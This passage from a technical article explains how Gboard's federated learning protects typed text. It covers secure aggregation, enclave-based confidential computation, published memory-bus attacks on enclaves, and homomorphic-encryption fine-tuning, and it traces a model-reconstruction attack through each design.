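- discard individual updates, unless secure aggregation hides them.

Secure aggregation also fails to hide a phone's update if the operator simulates the other phones. If 6,499 simulated phones all send zeros, the sum equals the one real phone's update. Google Research's *Synthetic and federated* therefore describes Gboard's arrangement as central differential privacy "with a trusted server."

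Adding the noise on the phones would reduce the need for this trust. Google did so for a model that helps Android users select text, but according to Daly and colleagues' 2024 paper, the noise was too small for a meaningful formal guarantee. DP-FTRL would be hard to run this way because its noise has to be coordinated across rounds, and the participating phones change from round to round.

### Keys released only to published code

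In 2024, Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Federated Computations*, proposed moving the server's work into trusted execution environments (TEEs), also called enclaves. An enclave is a protected region of a server. The processor encrypts its memory, so the machine's administrators are not supposed to be able to read it. The system works as follows:

1. *Attestation.* A key service starts inside an enclave and creates a public key for encrypting and a private key for decrypting. The processor measures the firmware, operating system and program as hashes, and signs them in a way that outsiders can trace back to the chip maker, AMD or Intel. The evidence also ties the public key to that program.
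2. *Public log.* For each task, Google writes an access policy that lists the programs allowed to process the data. It publishes signatures for the policy and the key service's software in Rekor, an append-only log run by an independent nonprofit.
3. *Upload.* The phone checks the attestation and the log entries. It then encrypts its data, ties the data to the policy, and uploads it.
4. *Key release.* An enclave that needs the data sends its own attestation to the key service. The service releases the decryption key only if the enclave's software matches the policy, and it tracks how often programs use the data.
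5. *Output.* The program adds noise and releases the result to the operator.

The key service also has to prevent repeated releases. Suppose a program releases a noised model every 10 rounds and crashes in round 206. The operator may restart it from the encrypted state saved after any of rounds 200 to 205, but not from an earlier state, because the program would then release the round 200 model again with different noise.

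Google first used the system in Gboard to discover new words. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) reported that it found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days. The privacy guarantee was $\varepsilon = \ln 3 \approx 1.1$ per device per week. The earlier method guaranteed only $\varepsilon = 10$ per device per day against a server that looked at individual uploads. Van Overveldt and Ramage expected to use enclaves for training "soon."

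In September 2026, Daly and colleagues reported that Gboard models now train this way in production. The phones upload encrypted training data, and the enclaves compute the updates. This does not meet the field's usual definition of federated learning, from 2019, which required raw data to stay with the client. The 2024 paper proposed a new definition, based on the client's control over who may process the data and how.

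Uploading once is much easier for a phone than training. The old system spent 38 days training a Japanese model and used data from 8.5 million of the 35.5 million phones available. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all. It can also spread each phone's contributions evenly over the rounds. For an English model trained for 5,000 rounds, a phone contributed at most three times, at least 1,822 rounds apart, compared with at most eight times, at least 561 rounds apart, in the old system. To reach $\rho = 0.232$, the new system needed a noise multiplier of 5.16, and the old one would have needed 9.54.

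In a live test with 3.5 million phones per group, the English model with $\rho = 0.215$ did about as well as the production model on typing speed and on how often people changed its suggestions. Daly and colleagues do not say whether it has replaced the production model. The largest model they have trained this way has 10 million parameters.

The log lets people discover a bad program but does not block it. A phone checks that Google has signed and published the program, but somebody else has to read the code to check that it protects privacy. Phones could require a second signature from an independent auditor, but according to Eichner and colleagues' March 2025 revision, the production system did not use this option. Users also have to trust the keyboard app, which handles the text before encryption and doesn't run in an enclave.

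### Reading the memory bus

Eichner and colleagues excluded physical attacks from their threat model, including attacks that read the traffic between a processor and its memory. Their reasons were that such attacks require great sophistication and have no known mitigation. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that weakened the claim about sophistication. Each used a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its socket.

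Battering RAM used about $50 worth of parts to redirect memory addresses on servers with DDR4 memory. WireTap recorded the memory traffic on such a server and recovered the key that Intel's older enclave technology, SGX, uses to sign attestations. TEE.fail recorded memory traffic on newer DDR5 servers for under $1,000 and recovered secret keys from enclaves built on Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, the two technologies in Google's training system.

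The attacks work because these processors encrypt memory deterministically. The same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so an attacker can recognize repeated values or put an old ciphertext back. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its ordinary software.

Intel and AMD answered that they do not promise protection against physical attacks of this kind. Few outsiders can open a server in a guarded data center, but the operator can, and the enclaves were supposed to remove the need to trust the operator. Eichner and colleagues argue that privacy holds as long as either the hardware works as promised or nobody has compromised the rest of the platform. A dishonest operator with a working memory-bus attack would break both conditions.

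An attacker with a stolen attestation key can do more damage than one with access to a single enclave. They can falsely certify that ordinary software is running in an enclave, and a key service that accepted the certification would send that software the decryption keys. The service could accept only chips on a list of known machines, but the operator would still own those machines.

Google's later publications address parts of the problem. Google says in a technical brief that the nodes of Private AI Compute, a separate service that runs large models in the cloud, are "hardened against physical exfiltration of data." Daly and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that current enclaves have security limitations, but do not discuss the memory-bus attacks.

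Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, expect researchers to keep finding side channels, which leak information through such things as timing or memory access patterns, so they also run a secure aggregation protocol inside the enclave. Each phone sends one encrypted message, and small committees of phones help decrypt only the noised total, so a broken enclave would not expose individual messages. Google is using this to collect statistics from SafetyCore, an Android safety service. Gboard's training is harder to protect this way because the server has to compute gradients from each phone's text, not just add up numbers.

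### Computing without the key

Homomorphic encryption removes the need to trust a chip, because the server calculates with numbers it cannot decrypt. In a toy version, the secret key is 100, and a client encrypts a small number by adding a random multiple of 100, so 4 might become 704 and 2 might become 302. The server can add these to get 1,006 or multiply them to get 212,608. The client divides each result by 100 and keeps the remainder, which gives 6 and 8, the correct sum and product. Real schemes also add small random errors, because otherwise an attacker could work out the key. These schemes allow only a limited number of multiplications before the ciphertext needs refreshing, which is slow.

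*HE-OFT* (Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü, 2026) uses homomorphic encryption for one-shot fine-tuning by organizations with confidential data. Each client starts from the same public model and trains a small adapter and a classification head, which is the last layer. The client keeps the adapter, encrypts the change in its head, and uploads the encrypted change once. The server combines the clients' encrypted changes into a shared head without decrypting them.

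The clients hold shares of the decryption key, and the server holds none. In the version that Kanpak and colleagues tested, decryption requires every client. To classify a new record, a client computes the record's features, encrypts them, and sends them to the server. The server applies the encrypted head and picks the highest-scoring class without decrypting anything. The clients then jointly convert the encrypted answer so that only the client that asked can read it. The record and the answer stay hidden from the server, and the shared head stays hidden from both the server and the clients.

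The combined models were right 61 to 79 percent of the time, compared with 20 to 48 percent for a client training alone. But one answer took between 7 and 29 minutes on a single processor core, or 56 to 255 seconds with a graphics processor. Each query required up to 1.6 gibibytes of traffic when the clients refreshed the ciphertexts, and 13.5 mebibytes when the server did. This much time and traffic may be acceptable for a few difficult medical cases, but a keyboard has to respond almost instantly.

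The server must also follow the protocol. Clients cannot see what a ciphertext contains, so a dishonest server could ask them to decrypt part of the shared head instead of an answer. A client could also solve for the head if the server returned scores, using one more query than there are features. Returning only the class makes this harder but not impossible, so the system also limits the number of queries per client.

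### Following the reconstruction attack through the system

Gboard's early system gave the operator individual clients' exchanges, which local model reconstruction needs, but perhaps too few of them. For the 2023 next-word models, each phone contributed at most two to eight times per training run, while Driouich and colleagues used 100 exchanges to approximate a much smaller network. A phone's text also changes between contributions, which changes its local model. The operator could still have kept the last model a phone returned, or recovered typed words from a single update without reconstructing the model.

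The timer also slows an active attack. With a six-day wait, the 50 forged rounds that Diana and colleagues used would take about 300 days. The timer is weak protection against the operator, who chooses the length of the wait.

With secure aggregation, the operator sees only sums of updates from thousands of phones. Each phone contributes to so few of these sums that a passive operator cannot realistically separate out its updates. An active operator can still isolate one phone's update by sending every other phone a model that cannot learn, or by filling the rest of the round with fake phones.

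Noise added after summing hides a phone's update from other phones and later users of the model, but not from the operator. In the British English example, one phone's update has a length of at most 5, while the noise in a single round has a standard deviation of at least 35 in any direction. Because the privacy guarantee covers the whole device, it also limits what other phones and later users can learn about that phone's overall pattern.

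Enclaves prevent the attack because the phone no longer exchanges models with the server. The operator sees encrypted uploads, which of them each round uses, and noised models. A forged starting model would not help the operator, since the noise is large enough to hide whatever the program computes from one phone's data.

If the enclaves fail, however, an attacker could learn more than under the old system. With the key service's private keys, the attacker could read the uploaded text itself until the keys expire, and could then train any phone's local model directly. For the Japanese model, that would expose data from up to 17.8 million phones.

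In *HE-OFT*, the client's single upload is the change to a head that it trained alone, so it contains part of what the attacker is looking for. Encryption hides that change even if the server and all the other clients pool what they have, as long as they follow the protocol.
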